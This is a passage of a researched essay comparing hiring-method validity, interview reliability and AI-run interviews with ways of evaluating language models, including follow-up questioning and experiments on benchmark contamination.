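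Schmidt and Hunter also give a formula for how much a selection method raises output. The average gain per person hired, compared with picking at random, is the method's validity times the standard deviation of output between workers times the average score of those hired (in standard deviations above the average applicant). In skilled jobs, the standard deviation of output is about 32 per cent of average output, and the better-scoring half of applicants average 0.8 standard deviations above the pool. An employer who hired that half using a structured interview would raise output by about 13 per cent on the 1998 validity figure and 11 per cent on the 2022 figure. An unstructured interview would raise it by about 5 per cent on the 2022 figure.

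### How the range correction works

Suppose a firm hires only the fastest typists among its applicants. Typing speed will then say little about who does best in the office, because everybody there types fast, even though it would have been a good way to choose among the applicants. This is range restriction, the shrinking of a correlation when researchers can observe only selected candidates, who differ less than all applicants. The usual correction is:

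r_c = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among the people hired, and u is the standard deviation of all applicants' test scores divided by that of the scores of the people hired. With r = 0.25 and u = 1.5, the numerator is 0.375 and the denominator is √(1 + 0.0625 × 1.25), or about 1.04, so the corrected correlation is about 0.36. When u is 1, the correlation does not change.

Nobody in this dispute objects to the formula, but calculating u requires the applicants' scores, and a concurrent study has no applicants. Meta-analysts usually took the average u from the few studies that reported it and applied it to the rest. The 1998 figures for interviews come from *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994), which analyzed 245 correlations covering 86,311 people. It had a value of u for only 14 of the studies and used their average, 1.47, to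 correct everything.

Sackett and colleagues object that only predictive studies can report u, and in those studies the employer may have hired people based on the score being studied. Hiring on that score greatly narrows its spread among those hired. If a firm hires the top half of applicants on a test, the standard deviation of scores among those hired is 0.60 of the applicants', so u is 1.67.

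In a concurrent study the employer chose its staff in some other way, perhaps by interview, and the test came later. Choosing on the interview narrows the test scores only as far as the two go together. Let ρ be the correlation between the test and the old hiring method among applicants, and let s be the standard deviation of the old method's scores among the people hired, with the applicants' set at 1. Then:

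test standard deviation among those hired = √(1 − ρ²(1 − s²))

If the firm again took the top half, s is 0.60. With ρ = 0.5, about the highest correlation Sackett and colleagues could find between two different hiring methods, the result is 0.92, so u is only 1.09. An observed validity of 0.25 should then rise to 0.27, but correcting it with 1.67 would give 0.40. The charge of overcorrection is that meta-analysts took a large u from a minority of studies and applied it to the majority, where it didn't apply.

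Some meta-analysts had no value for u, so they estimated it from the share of applicants hired, assuming that firms hired on test scores alone. College admissions data show that this method can overestimate u. Across 174 American colleges that made offers to 62 per cent of applicants on average, it gives a u of 1.54 for SAT scores, while the actual average from the colleges' own records was 1.2.

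One reviewer of the 2022 paper opened with "Why didn't you publish this 40 years ago".

### Why each figure moved

Overcorrection matters most for cognitive ability, and it doesn't explain every drop in the table. The 0.51 for cognitive ability comes from John Hunter's analysis of the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), which the US Employment Service tried out in hundreds of jobs. Hunter's estimates ran from 0.23 for unskilled work to 0.58 for professional and managerial work, and Schmidt and Hunter used the one for jobs of medium complexity.

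For the medium jobs, the observed correlation was 0.28. Correcting for disagreement between supervisors raised it to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction with u = 1.5 raised it to 0.51. Hunter had no applicants' scores, so he pooled the scores of employees from all the jobs and used their spread as the applicant spread for each job. Sackett and colleagues argue that employees' scores can't have been that much narrower in range than applicants', because none of these employers had used the GATB to hire. To narrow the range that much, even a firm that took only one applicant in twenty would have needed an earlier hiring method that correlated about 0.8 with the test.

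Without the range correction, the estimate is 0.36. Sackett and colleagues then included jobs of every complexity, a newer set of 264 GATB studies and two European meta-analyses, which lowered the average to 0.31. Dropping the correction therefore accounts for about 0.15 of the total fall of 0.20, and using different studies accounts for about 0.05.

The estimate for structured interviews fell less than it would have from dropping the range correction alone, because it also includes newer evidence. Dropping the correction lowered McDaniel and colleagues' figure from 0.51 to 0.37. A 2014 meta-analysis by Huffcutt and colleagues gave 0.45 after Sackett's team redid its corrections, and the weighted average of the two is 0.42. Huffcutt's team had published 0.70, assuming that employers in the concurrent studies had hired only 5 per cent of applicants.

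The estimated validity of unstructured interviews fell from 0.38 to 0.19. Sackett and colleagues attribute this to the range correction, but by their numbers the correction accounts for only the drop from 0.38 to 0.27. The remaining 0.08 comes from the 2014 meta-analysis, which gave 0.18 and gets more weight because it covers 2,594 people, compared with 531 people in nine studies for the older figure. The 1998 interview figures were also somewhat high because Schmidt and Hunter used only studies in which supervisors made their ratings for research purposes. Across all of McDaniel's studies, the fully corrected values were 0.44 for structured interviews and 0.33 for unstructured ones.

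Work samples had the largest fall, from 0.54 to 0.33, because Sackett and colleagues replaced the old figure, which came from a 1974 review that predated meta-analysis, with one from a 2005 meta-analysis of 54 studies. Overcorrection played no part, since Schmidt and Hunter hadn't corrected the old figure for range restriction. The figure for job knowledge, 0.40, also comes from a different meta-analysis, and it covers only tests written for the job in question. Including tests of irrelevant knowledge, such as mechanical aptitude tests for stenographers, lowered the observed correlation from 0.31 to 0.22.

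The figure for integrity tests is the least settled. It averages the results of two careful meta-analyses, 0.44 and 0.18, and nobody has worked out why they differ.

### The objections and the reply

Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, defend the old figures. Employers dismiss weak staff and promote strong ones, and the best candidates turn offers down, so current employees vary less than applicants do, whatever the firm used to select them. Some firms also run concurrent studies on tests they already use for hiring. Ones and Viswesvaran stress that Hunter worked from the standard deviations printed in the GATB manual, whereas Sackett's team reasoned about how large the restriction ought to be. They reject leaving a correlation uncorrected when u is unknown, because "conservative estimates are by definition biased estimates".

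Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, object to using one rule for all methods. They report values of u of about 1.1 for personality scales and 1.4 for cognitive tests. Where applicants' scores are missing, they would take the spread from national norms and reduce it somewhat, since applicants for one job vary less than the whole workforce. In an earlier critique, *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) described settings in which concurrent studies would show substantial restriction. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) replied in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* that such settings exist but are too uncommon to make up most of the evidence.

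Schoen (2023), by contrast, argues in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions* that any use of corrected validities for hiring is a dubious practice. Sackett's team disagrees, because an employer wants to know how well a test will work among applicants, and the raw correlation among employees understates that if employees' scores vary less than applicants' scores.

In their 2023 reply, Sackett and colleagues repeated Hunter's method on the newer GATB studies, which cover about 38,000 people. They reduced the pooled spread by 10 per cent because applicants for one job vary less than the workforce as a whole, and got a u of only 1.06. They also cite two researchers who went back to the technical reports behind Hunter's data and found less restriction than he did. With the same 10 per cent reduction, that finding gives a u of about 1.16.

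Critics had quoted part of a sentence from a 1984 meta-analysis as finding similar validities in concurrent and predictive studies. Sackett and colleagues quoted the rest, which adds that validity was lower when employers had used the test to hire. For cognitive tests, the observed validity was 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies where employers hadn't used the test to hire, and 0.26 in predictive studies where they had.

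The effect of each position is easy to compare by putting Hunter's 0.36 through the formula:

- Hunter's own u of 1.5 gives 0.50, which he published as 0.51.
- Reducing his applicant spread by 10 per cent, which Ones and Viswesvaran would find preferable to no correction, makes u 1.35 and gives 0.46.
- The re-reading of his technical reports gives 0.41.
- The u from the newer studies gives 0.38.
- No correction leaves 0.36.

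The true values may be somewhat higher, since this formula assumes that employers hired on the test itself and tends to correct too little when they hired on something else. Still, the reply's case against Hunter's 1.5 seems stronger, because two separate sets of numbers now contradict that figure. The critics are right that making no correction probably gives values that are a little too low, and the reply's own evidence supports a modest correction for the older studies.

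The effect on the ranking is less clear. Correcting both methods by a factor of about 1.5 leaves structured interviews well ahead of cognitive tests. If only cognitive tests are corrected, by the factor of 1.4 that Oh, Mendoza and Le report, they rise from 0.31 to 0.42, equal to structured interviews. The order therefore depends on whether the range of employees' scores has narrowed more for tests than for interviews, and few studies have the applicant data needed to determine this.

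### Newer studies and the spread between settings

*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), a later meta-analysis co-written by Sackett, lowered the validity estimate for cognitive ability again, to 0.22 in studies from this century. Sackett's team suggests that jobs now involve more teamwork and less manufacturing, so supervisors rate more things that have little to do with reasoning. Ones and Viswesvaran find this implausible, since work has also become more complex. After seeing an early version of the paper, they also suspected that the sample was biased, because nearly everybody accepted ability tests by 2000 and the researchers still publishing on them might mostly have had a rival method to promote. Sackett's team then added unpublished studies from consultants, compared studies with and without a rival method, and found no difference in validity.

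The main new work on interviews is *Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs* (Wingate, Bourdage and Steel, 2025), a meta-analysis that separates interviews by what they measure. According to a trade-press report, *Are job interviews failing us* (Recruiting News Network, 2024), the sample included more than 30,000 people, and interviews explained 9 per cent of the variance in job performance. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.3, which lies between the 2022 figures for structured and unstructured interviews.

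Situational judgment tests have predicted job performance less well in a shortened form. *The validity of single-response situational judgment tests* (2025) reports a corrected correlation of 0.20 with job performance, based mostly on laboratory studies where test-takers had little at stake.

All these figures are averages, and validity varies widely between settings. For structured interviews, the middle 80 per cent of validities run from 0.18 to 0.66, and Sackett and colleagues say that people should read the average as "0.42, plus or minus 0.24". At the low end, a structured interview is about as good as the average unstructured one. For unstructured interviews, the same range runs from about zero to 0.40. A cautious employer might prefer a questionnaire about candidates' pasts, scored with weights fitted to data, because its validity averages 0.38 but should exceed 0.26 in nine settings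 out of ten.

Part of this spread probably reflects how carefully employers prepare, such as whether they analyse the job and train their interviewers. Some of it arises because studies define "overall performance" differently. But much of it may arise because structured interviews can differ in almost everything except their structure.

### An interview is a method, not an ability

A structured interview is a method of collecting answers, whereas cognitive ability is a construct, which is something a method tries to measure. A table that ranks one above the other is comparing different kinds of thing. The same method can also measure different constructs. In a structured interview for nurses, a hospital could test knowledge by asking about the safe dose of a drug, test judgment by asking which of four patients to see first, or learn something about social skill by asking how the candidate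 once calmed an angry relative. A nurse could do well on one of these interviews and badly on another.

Hough and Oswald (2023) argue in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* that validity depends heavily on whether a method measures the same qualities as the outcome. In one study they cite, situational judgment tests about dealing with people predicted students' performance at medical schools that emphasised patient care, but not at schools that emphasised basic science. They also quote an earlier meta-analysis that attributed the success of structured interviews partly to their focus on qualities more closely related to job performance. But they report a 2022 meta-analysis in which matching a narrow mental ability to the tasks of a job made no substantial difference.

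Unstructured interviews, at 0.19, predict job performance less well than cognitive tests, whether the figure for those tests is 0.31 or the newer 0.22, so the ranking does not show that interviews in general are better than tests. The best kind of interview, the structured interview, scores 0.42, which is not clearly better than the 0.40 for the best kind of test, a written test of job knowledge. Most of the methods near the top of the table take their content from the job, whether the candidate talks, writes or does the work.

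Unstructured interviews, which let the interviewer follow up on answers freely, have less than half the validity of structured ones. A structured interview has set questions and a set scoring guide, so it is more like a benchmark with free-form answers than like Erlwanger's talks with Benny. The difference in validity is evidence against the intuition that a free conversation reveals more, but it doesn't prove that follow-up questions do harm, because unstructured interviews also tend to lack a scoring guide and cover less relevant subjects.

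A method with a lower correlation can still add to what another method predicts. Sackett and colleagues combined six methods, including structured interviews and cognitive tests. Removing the cognitive test lowered the combination's validity from 0.66 to 0.46 on the older figures, and from 0.61 to 0.56 on the newer ones. The test still adds something, but an employer could now reasonably decide that the gain isn't worth the large differences in average scores between racial groups.

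A fair test of the interview format would ask people the same questions aloud and on paper. The closest comparison in these figures is between structured interviews, at 0.42, and situational judgment tests, at 0.26, because designers often build both from the same collection of difficult situations at work. Interviews may do better because speaking freely lets candidates show knowledge that a list of options hides. But Hough and Oswald raise the possibility that likeable people get higher marks from both interviewers and, later, supervisors. That would raise the interview's correlation with ratings even if the interviewer learned nothing more about how well the candidate can do the job.

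## When do interviews mislead the interviewer?

Interviewers may all overrate the same candidate because they find that person likeable. They also disagree, so a candidate's result depends partly on who asked the questions. An employer can discover disagreement by repeating the interview with a different interviewer, but this won't reveal a mistake that every interviewer makes.

### Would another interviewer agree?

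When three managers interview a nurse together, they hear the same answers and can differ only in how they judge them. The answers themselves can also vary if each manager meets the nurse alone on a different day. The nurse may have slept badly before one interview, or may think of a good example in one and forget it in another.

*Employment Interview Reliability* (Huffcutt, Culbertson and Weyhrauch, 2013) pooled 125 estimates of agreement between interviewers, with a total sample of 32,428. Agreement averaged 0.74 for panels and 0.44 for separate interviews. The 0.44 is the better guide to whether a candidate would get the same result from another interviewer next week, because panel members all watch the same interview and their agreement doesn't reflect how the candidate's performance varies from day to day.

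Structure makes interviews less misleading. Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues (2014), in *The Structured Employment Interview*, count twelve meta-analyses that favour structured interviews over unstructured ones, including one on reliability by Conway, Jako and Goodman (1995). But *Employment Interview Reliability* found that when different people interviewed a candidate separately, they agreed less than expected, even if the interviews were highly structured. Asking set questions doesn't prevent a candidate from performing worse on some days than on others.

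Low reliability limits validity. In the standard model of test scores, each score is a true value plus random error, and reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the true values. Random error in the interview has nothing to do with random error in later job ratings, so it can only weaken the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(interview reliability × rating reliability)

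The true correlation can't be more than 1, so the observed correlation can't be more than the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.44 for separate interviews and 0.60 for supervisors' ratings, the most it can be is √(0.44 × 0.60), or about 0.51.

The validity estimates for hiring methods already correct for disagreement between supervisors, so an interview with a reliability of 0.44 could have a validity of at most √0.44, or 0.66. Structured interviews, at 0.42, and unstructured ones, at 0.19, are well below that. For random error alone to explain a validity of 0.19, an interview's reliability would have to be about 0.04. Unstructured interviews are probably not that unreliable, so much of their low validity must come from impressions that are fairly stable but have little to do with the job.

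Employers can reduce random error by averaging several interviewers. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k interviewers, where r is the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If one interviewer's ratings have a reliability of 0.50, the combined ratings of three interviewers have a reliability of 0.75. Starting from 0.44, three interviewers reach 0.70. The gain in validity is smaller, because validity rises only with the square root of reliability. Raising reliability from 0.50 to 0.75 multiplies validity by 1.22, which would lift the validity of an unstructured interview from 0.19 to 0.23.

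The formula assumes that each interviewer's errors are independent. If the managers compare notes before scoring, or all favor confident people, averaging their scores doesn't remove the error they share. When three managers interview the nurse as a panel, a bad day for the nurse can also lower all three scores.

### Interviews that made forecasts worse

An interview with some validity can still do harm if the interviewer would have forecast better without it. Few studies check this, because doing so requires forecasts from the same people with and without an interview. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) collected both in *Belief in the unstructured interview*.

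Researchers had 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interview another student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's average grade for one semester. The researchers also gave the interviewers the student's earlier grade average and told them that it was the best statistical predictor of later grades. Most of the interviewers also predicted the average grade of a student they had not met, using only background information.

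The interviewers' predictions of students' grades correlated 0.61 with the actual grades for students they had not met, but 0.31 for students they had interviewed. An interviewer who ignored the conversation and wrote down the student's earlier grade average would have done much better, since that average correlated 0.65 with the actual grades.

Dana and colleagues call this effect dilution, meaning that irrelevant details lead people to rely less on the good information they already have. The correlation of 0.31 would look respectable in a table of hiring methods, even though adding the interview made predictions less accurate here. People who choose an AI model may run a similar risk, because they often start with a good predictor, the model's benchmark average, and then chat with the model.

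The experiment also tested whether interviewers could tell good information from nonsense. About a third of them asked yes-or-no and either-or questions, which the student answered honestly for ten minutes and then by a secret rule. The student said yes if the first letters of the question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. So "Do you enjoy hard classes?" got a yes and "Do you often study alone?" got a no, whatever the truth.

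None of these interviews broke down. Interviewers who got random answers rated the value of the information at 3.31 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.00 for those who got honest answers to the same kind of question and 3.12 for those who could ask anything. Differences this small could be chance. The random answers didn't make predictions less accurate either.

Dana and colleagues call this ability to build a story out of anything sensemaking. In their example, somebody told a woman the wrong time for a job interview, so she arrived 25 minutes late thinking she was five minutes early. She got the job, and one interviewer later praised how composed she had been after arriving so late. The panel had asked nothing that revealed she didn't know she was late.

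Interviews did not make forecasts worse in a second experiment, where 64 students watched recorded interviews. Their predictions correlated 0.28 with the grades after a recording and 0.26 without one. Earlier grades were less predictive this time, with a correlation of 0.37, so there was less useful information to dilute. When the researchers revealed that half the recordings contained random answers, the viewers recognised 29 of the 32 honest interviews, but they also judged 19 of the 32 random ones to be honest. In a third study, 57 per cent of 169 students ranked a random interview above no interview as an aid to prediction.

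The evidence of harm comes from one experiment, with untrained interviewers and seven semesters' grades from five students. Employers also rarely have a predictor as good as past grades are for future grades. The evidence of false confidence is stronger, since random answers seemed as informative as honest ones in both experiments.

A larger test of interviews happened by accident in 1979, when a new law required the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to take 50 extra students near the end of its admissions season. The school had already rejected these students, largely because of unstructured interviews. Dana and colleagues report that by the end of medical school and one further year of training, these students and those first chosen did not differ meaningfully in dropout rates, academic and clinical performance, or honours. With only 50 extra students, the comparison could have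 missed a difference of up to about 0.3 standard deviations.

### What structure is known to improve

Levashina and colleagues use a list of 15 components of structure that Campion, Palmer and Campion drew up in 1997. They looked for these components in 104 interviews described in later research and found about six in a typical one. "Structured interview" can therefore mean quite different things, and researchers know much more about the benefits of the whole package than about those of each part. Four parts matter most for comparing interviews with benchmarks:

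- **Set questions** appeared in 74 per cent of the interviews. They make answers comparable, but they don't control how the interviewer judges them. In one experiment, structuring only the content of an interview reduced bias against overweight applicants, and structuring the scoring as well eliminated it.
- **Anchored scales**, which appeared in 66 per cent, describe what a poor, adequate or excellent answer sounds like. They direct the interviewer's attention to the content of the answer, which is probably one reason why charm counts for less in structured interviews.
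- **Limits on prompting** appeared in only 27 per cent. They stop an interviewer from helping some candidates more than others, but they may also prevent useful questions. Two studies compared interviewers' judgments of personality with candidates' descriptions of themselves. In one, structured interviews agreed better (0.37 against 0.22), and in the other, unstructured ones did (0.61 against 0.50).
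- **Independent ratings** are what the Spearman-Brown formula assumes. Some 45 per cent of the interviews used several interviewers, but only 4 per cent had a rule against discussing candidates between interviews.

Scoring each answer as soon as the candidate gives it may also help. Older studies of structured interviews found larger differences between racial groups than newer ones, and interviewers in the older studies more often gave their ratings at the end. Levashina and colleagues noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so the link still needs to be tested.

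Only 11 per cent of the interviews used a formula to combine the ratings, which is a pity because a formula is an obvious remedy for dilution. An employer who gives the interview a fixed weight alongside a test score will still count the test after a memorable conversation.

The wording of the questions affects what an interview measures. Interviewers may ask what a candidate would do in an imagined situation or what the candidate did in a real one. Raters agree about equally well on both kinds of question (0.79 and 0.76). But even when both are designed to measure the same quality, questions about imagined situations seem to measure mostly job knowledge or cognitive ability, while questions about real ones measure mostly experience.

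### Group differences in interviews and tests

Interviews have a reputation for letting in prejudice, and tests have a reputation for excluding minorities. Sackett and colleagues list how far the average score of Black applicants or employees in the United States falls below that of white ones, in standard deviations:

| Hiring method | Difference in average scores |
|---|---|
| Cognitive ability test | 0.79 |
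| Work sample | 0.67 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.54 |
| Situational judgment test | 0.34 to 0.39 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.32 |
| Structured interview | 0.23 |

Suppose an employer accepts everyone who scores above the average for white applicants, so that half of the white applicants pass. If scores follow a bell curve, about 21 per cent of Black applicants would pass the cognitive test and about 41 per cent the structured interview.

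A difference in average scores between groups isn't necessarily bias. It may come from irrelevant difficulty in the test, or from unequal schooling that also affects how people do the job. A small difference doesn't prove that a method is fair either, because random error shrinks differences between groups. If an interview measured exactly what the cognitive test measures, but with a reliability of 0.44, the difference of 0.79 would shrink to about 0.52. The actual differences for interviews are 0.23 and 0.32, so interviews must also be measuring something else.

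The interview figures may be out of date. They match those of a 1998 meta-analysis, but Levashina and colleagues pooled ten later studies of structured interviews and found differences by race, sex and disability close to zero. Nearly all of the 121,571 people in those studies came from three field studies, so the result depends on how well those employers designed their interviews. Large studies of structured interviews have also found that candidates gain little or no advantage from sharing the interviewer's race or sex. The evidence on disability is much more limited, since it all comes from laboratory studies, in which students typically watched actors play disabled applicants.

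### Charm, faking and leaked questions

A halo effect occurs when one good quality raises a person's marks on unrelated ones, as when an interviewer mistakes a warm manner for technical skill. The effect can start before the first question, and Levashina and colleagues cite research in which impressions from small talk predicted both practice-interview ratings and real job offers. Relying on such impressions may be reasonable when hiring a restaurant server, whose job is partly to make a good impression quickly, but it mostly introduces error when hiring an engineer. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, warns that AI interviews can also reward a communication style unrelated to job performance.

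Candidates try to create these impressions, a practice psychologists call impression management. Smiling, eye contact and other nonverbal tactics correlated 0.40 with ratings in loosely structured interviews and 0.30 in highly structured ones. The correlations for flattery, self-promotion and other verbal tactics were 0.27 and 0.17. Structure weakens the effect of these tactics but doesn't remove it, and almost all candidates still use them.

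Some self-promotion is legitimate. A candidate who describes a real achievement attractively gives the interviewer useful information, and a common questionnaire about self-promotion doesn't separate such descriptions from exaggeration. But outright faking is also common. In one study, most undergraduates who had interviewed for jobs had faked to some degree, though they faked less in structured interviews.

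The stakes of an interview also affect how much it reveals. In another experiment, experienced interviewers rated students' personalities in structured interviews. When the students were told to be honest, the ratings correlated with their own descriptions of themselves on several traits, at between 0.20 and 0.43. When they were told to behave like job applicants, no correlation was statistically significant.

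Coaching is a harder problem for structured interviews than for free conversation, because a short list of set questions can leak. Candidates post interview questions on sites such as Glassdoor, which is the human equivalent of benchmark contamination. In 2014, Levashina and colleagues listed the extent of this leakage and its effect on validity as open questions.

Telling every candidate in advance what the interview measures might make coaching less of an advantage. Candidates got higher ratings in studies that tried this, and one study also found better reliability and predictive validity. But candidates who can work out for themselves what an interviewer is looking for tend to get better ratings, and some researchers would keep the criteria secret for that reason.

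### When an AI interviewed the applicants

Human interviewers often depart from their interview guide, so a more consistent interviewer might collect better information. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested a voice agent, a language model that holds spoken conversations, at a company that recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, they randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to three groups. The AI was to interview 40,103 of the applicants, human recruiters were to interview 13,557, and the other 13,396 could choose either.

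Recruiters and the AI used the same guide of up to 14 topics, and both could adapt their follow-up questions. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. Applicants then took a test of English and analytical skills. Recruiters made every hiring decision after reviewing the interview and the test scores, and they knew whether an AI had asked the questions.

| Share of all applicants who | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
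|---|---|---|
| received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| were still there after a month | 5.42% | 4.62% |

All three differences are too large to be due to chance. Most recruiters at the company had predicted that the AI would do no better than they did. The 2026 revision of *Voice AI in Firms* adds that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

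Among people who started work, 82 per cent stayed for a month, whether an AI or a human had interviewed them. More of the applicants interviewed by the AI got offers, and more of those who accepted turned up and passed the final checks. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that among people who accepted an offer and started work, those the AI had interviewed were 6 per cent more likely to stay for a month. In the paper, that figure applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started.

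This is still a good result, because if recruiters had lowered their standards, they would probably have hired more people who failed to start or soon left, and that didn't happen. Jabarian and Henkel think the AI collected more useful information. Half of its interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters'. In Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?* (2025), Jabarian says the AI goes back to questions it has missed, while people adapt to each other.

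Some of the difference in coverage arose because recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early when the applicant didn't meet a requirement, such as living close enough, while the AI did so in about 7 per cent. The AI also broke down in 7 per cent of interviews, and in another 5 per cent the applicant refused to keep talking to it.

The 2026 abstract describes the AI's interviews as more structured and consistent but still responsive to each applicant, a combination it calls "controlled variance". *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*, an unsigned blog post about a January 2026 version of the study, reports that the order of topics correlated with the guide's at 0.53 for the AI and 0.33 for recruiters, and that the AI's questions were also closer to the guide's wording.

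However, consistent questioning is not the same as reliable judgment. To measure reliability, the researchers would have needed two separate interviews with the same applicant, and they report no such comparison. They also didn't correlate interview scores with later performance, so the experiment doesn't show how well either kind of interviewer predicts performance.

Having the AI lead the interview also separated the questioning from the judging, since recruiters who led an interview judged it themselves. Recruiters gave AI-led interviews higher scores but relied less on those scores and more on the language test. That fits Dana's experiments, where people who held an interview made worse forecasts and people who watched one did not. Part of the benefit might therefore come from this separation, which a company could also achieve with human interviewers.

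Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended, and the paper discloses this.

### Do adaptive follow-ups help?

The AI and the recruiters could both adapt their follow-up questions, so the experiment can't show whether adapting them was useful. Su, Liu and Hu (2026) tested this directly in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*. A language model interviewed 46 adults in writing for about an hour each. The adults then answered 25 questions about moral and social dilemmas, and another model, GPT-5, tried to predict their answers from the transcripts.

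The test of adaptivity involved 26 people who answered both adaptive and fixed follow-up questions. The interviewing model wrote three to five adaptive questions for each person about whatever was unclear, inconsistent or characteristic in their earlier answers. The researchers wrote four fixed questions for everyone. GPT-5 predicted 40.2 per cent of the answers correctly with the adaptive follow-ups and 39.4 per cent with the fixed ones. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −2.8 to +4.2 points, so a large benefit from adaptive questions is unlikely. GPT-5 used the fixed questions too, and cited them more often than the adaptive ones.

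But neither kind of follow-up had much chance to help, because even the whole interview barely improved GPT-5's accuracy on this task. Across all 46 people, GPT-5 got 40.0 per cent right with the full transcript and 39.2 per cent with no information about the person. Always guessing the most common answer would have got 40.7 per cent. The same transcripts did help GPT-5 identify people's self-reported Myers-Briggs personality types, raising its success rate from 32.6 to 54.3 per cent. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews bring out people's general traits but not the rules they use to make decisions.

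The result is a reason not to assume that a tailored question is more informative than a standard one. It is weaker evidence about tests of understanding, because the dilemmas had no right answers. When Benny said that .3 and .4 made .07, by contrast, Erlwanger could see that the answer was wrong and knew what to ask about next.

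## What do follow-up questions reveal about a model?

With an answer key, a language model can question another model much as Erlwanger questioned Benny. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*, gave this job to GPT-4o, which interviewed six models, including itself. The questions came from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and DepthQA, which asks for long explanations in science and technology. The models are old now, but the procedure shows clearly what an automated interview involves:

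1. The interviewer rewrites the benchmark question so that a memorised answer won't fit. For MATH it replaces a number with an unknown, so "you ate 1" chocolate becomes "you ate x". For DepthQA it writes a different question that the same reference solution answers.
2. It compares the model's answer with the reference solution and gives feedback on any mistake without stating the answer. The model tries again, and the hints get more specific with each attempt.
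3. It asks a follow-up question. A model that solved the MATH problem has to justify part of its solution, and a model that kept failing gets a question about whatever it misunderstood. On DepthQA, the interviewer asks about facts that the answer left out.
4. It writes a report that gives the score after each attempt, the score on the follow-ups, the types of error and a summary of the model's strengths and weaknesses.

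Follow-up questions can uncover faults that marking final answers would miss. In one interview that Kim and colleagues print, Llama 3.1 70B had to explain how to find three positive whole numbers a, b and c when ab = 52, ac = 234 and bc = 72. It gave the correct numbers, 13, 4 and 18, but its explanation contained two errors. It wrote that 234/52 is 9/4, when it is 9/2, and concluded that b² is 32. It then gave the square root of 32 as 4, which cancelled the first error.

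GPT-4o missed both errors. It called the explanation generally correct and objected to a doubling of b that doesn't appear in the printed answer. The revised explanation still contained both errors. The follow-up had produced good evidence of a problem, but the interviewer did not use it.

This was not an isolated case. When Kim and colleagues checked samples by hand, they judged 93.8 per cent of GPT-4o's follow-up questions and 85.8 per cent of its feedback to be sound. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as interviewer, they judged only 58.1 per cent of the feedback to be sound. AI examiners also make mistakes when they test people. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), an AI examiner kept asking students several questions at once. It was also supposed to choose one of eight case studies at random, but it chose the same one in six of seven consecutive exams.

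The follow-up scores are hard to compare between models. GPT-4o answered 93 per cent of its MATH follow-ups correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 76 per cent, but they got different questions, and the type of question depended on whether the model had solved the original problem. Kim and colleagues say the follow-ups are meant to explain a model's behaviour, not to rank models. They also had no fixed follow-ups on MATH and DepthQA to compare with the tailored ones. Su and colleagues included that control when they had a model interview people.

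Kim and colleagues did make that comparison on MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 tasks that each come with a fixed second question. All six models scored higher on GPT-4o's tailored follow-ups than on the fixed questions. GPT-4o got 8.52 out of 10 instead of 8.30, and Qwen-Math got 4.9 instead of 2.73. Some of the fixed questions refer back to the first answer and make little sense if that answer was wrong, a problem tailored questions can avoid. But the higher scores don't show that the tailored questions revealed more, because those questions may have been easier.

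### Rewriting and leaked answers

To test whether their method works despite contamination, Kim and colleagues trained several versions of two small open models, OLMoE and Zephyr. They trained some only on practice questions, from MATH or a similar set, and others on the MATH test questions. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

| Model and training | Original questions | Rewritten questions |
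|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, clean | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| OLMoE, trained on the test | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Zephyr, clean | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Zephyr, trained on the test | 0.42 | 0.11 |

(The averages for the contaminated models on the original questions look slightly off. The four OLMoE scores behind the 0.69 average 0.73, which makes the fall a little larger.)

The contaminated models lost most of their advantage in the interview, but the interview scores here come from the rewritten questions alone, before any feedback or follow-up. The loss therefore came entirely from rewriting the questions, which test designers can also do for a fixed test by rewriting each question once and giving the new version to every model. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) uses this design, comparing models' answers to original exam questions with their answers to systematically altered ones,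 without an interviewer.

Rewriting also changed how hard the questions were. GPT-4o was instructed to remove information that a solver needs. In the problem behind the Llama interview, it replaced the numbers 104, 468, 144 and 2006 with x, y, z and w. A solver could still write the product abc as √(xyz/8), but couldn't calculate the original answer, 936. Clean OLMoE models' scores fell from 0.08 to 0.05, and the score of GPT-4o, which Kim and colleagues hadn't trained on the test, fell from 0.553 to 0.444. Missing numbers, rather than memorised answers, could therefore explain some of the drop in the contaminated models' scores.

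In *KIEval*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024) started with a benchmark question and had GPT-4 question the model being tested for up to five rounds about the knowledge behind it. GPT-4, in a separate role, graded each answer from 1 to 4 on accuracy, logic, relevance, coherence and conciseness. Yu and colleagues then trained versions of Llama 2 7B on the test questions of ARC-Challenge, a school science benchmark.

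| Training | Benchmark score | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| Test answers included late in training | 69.8 | 56.1 |
| Test answers included early in training | 76.8 | 51.2 |

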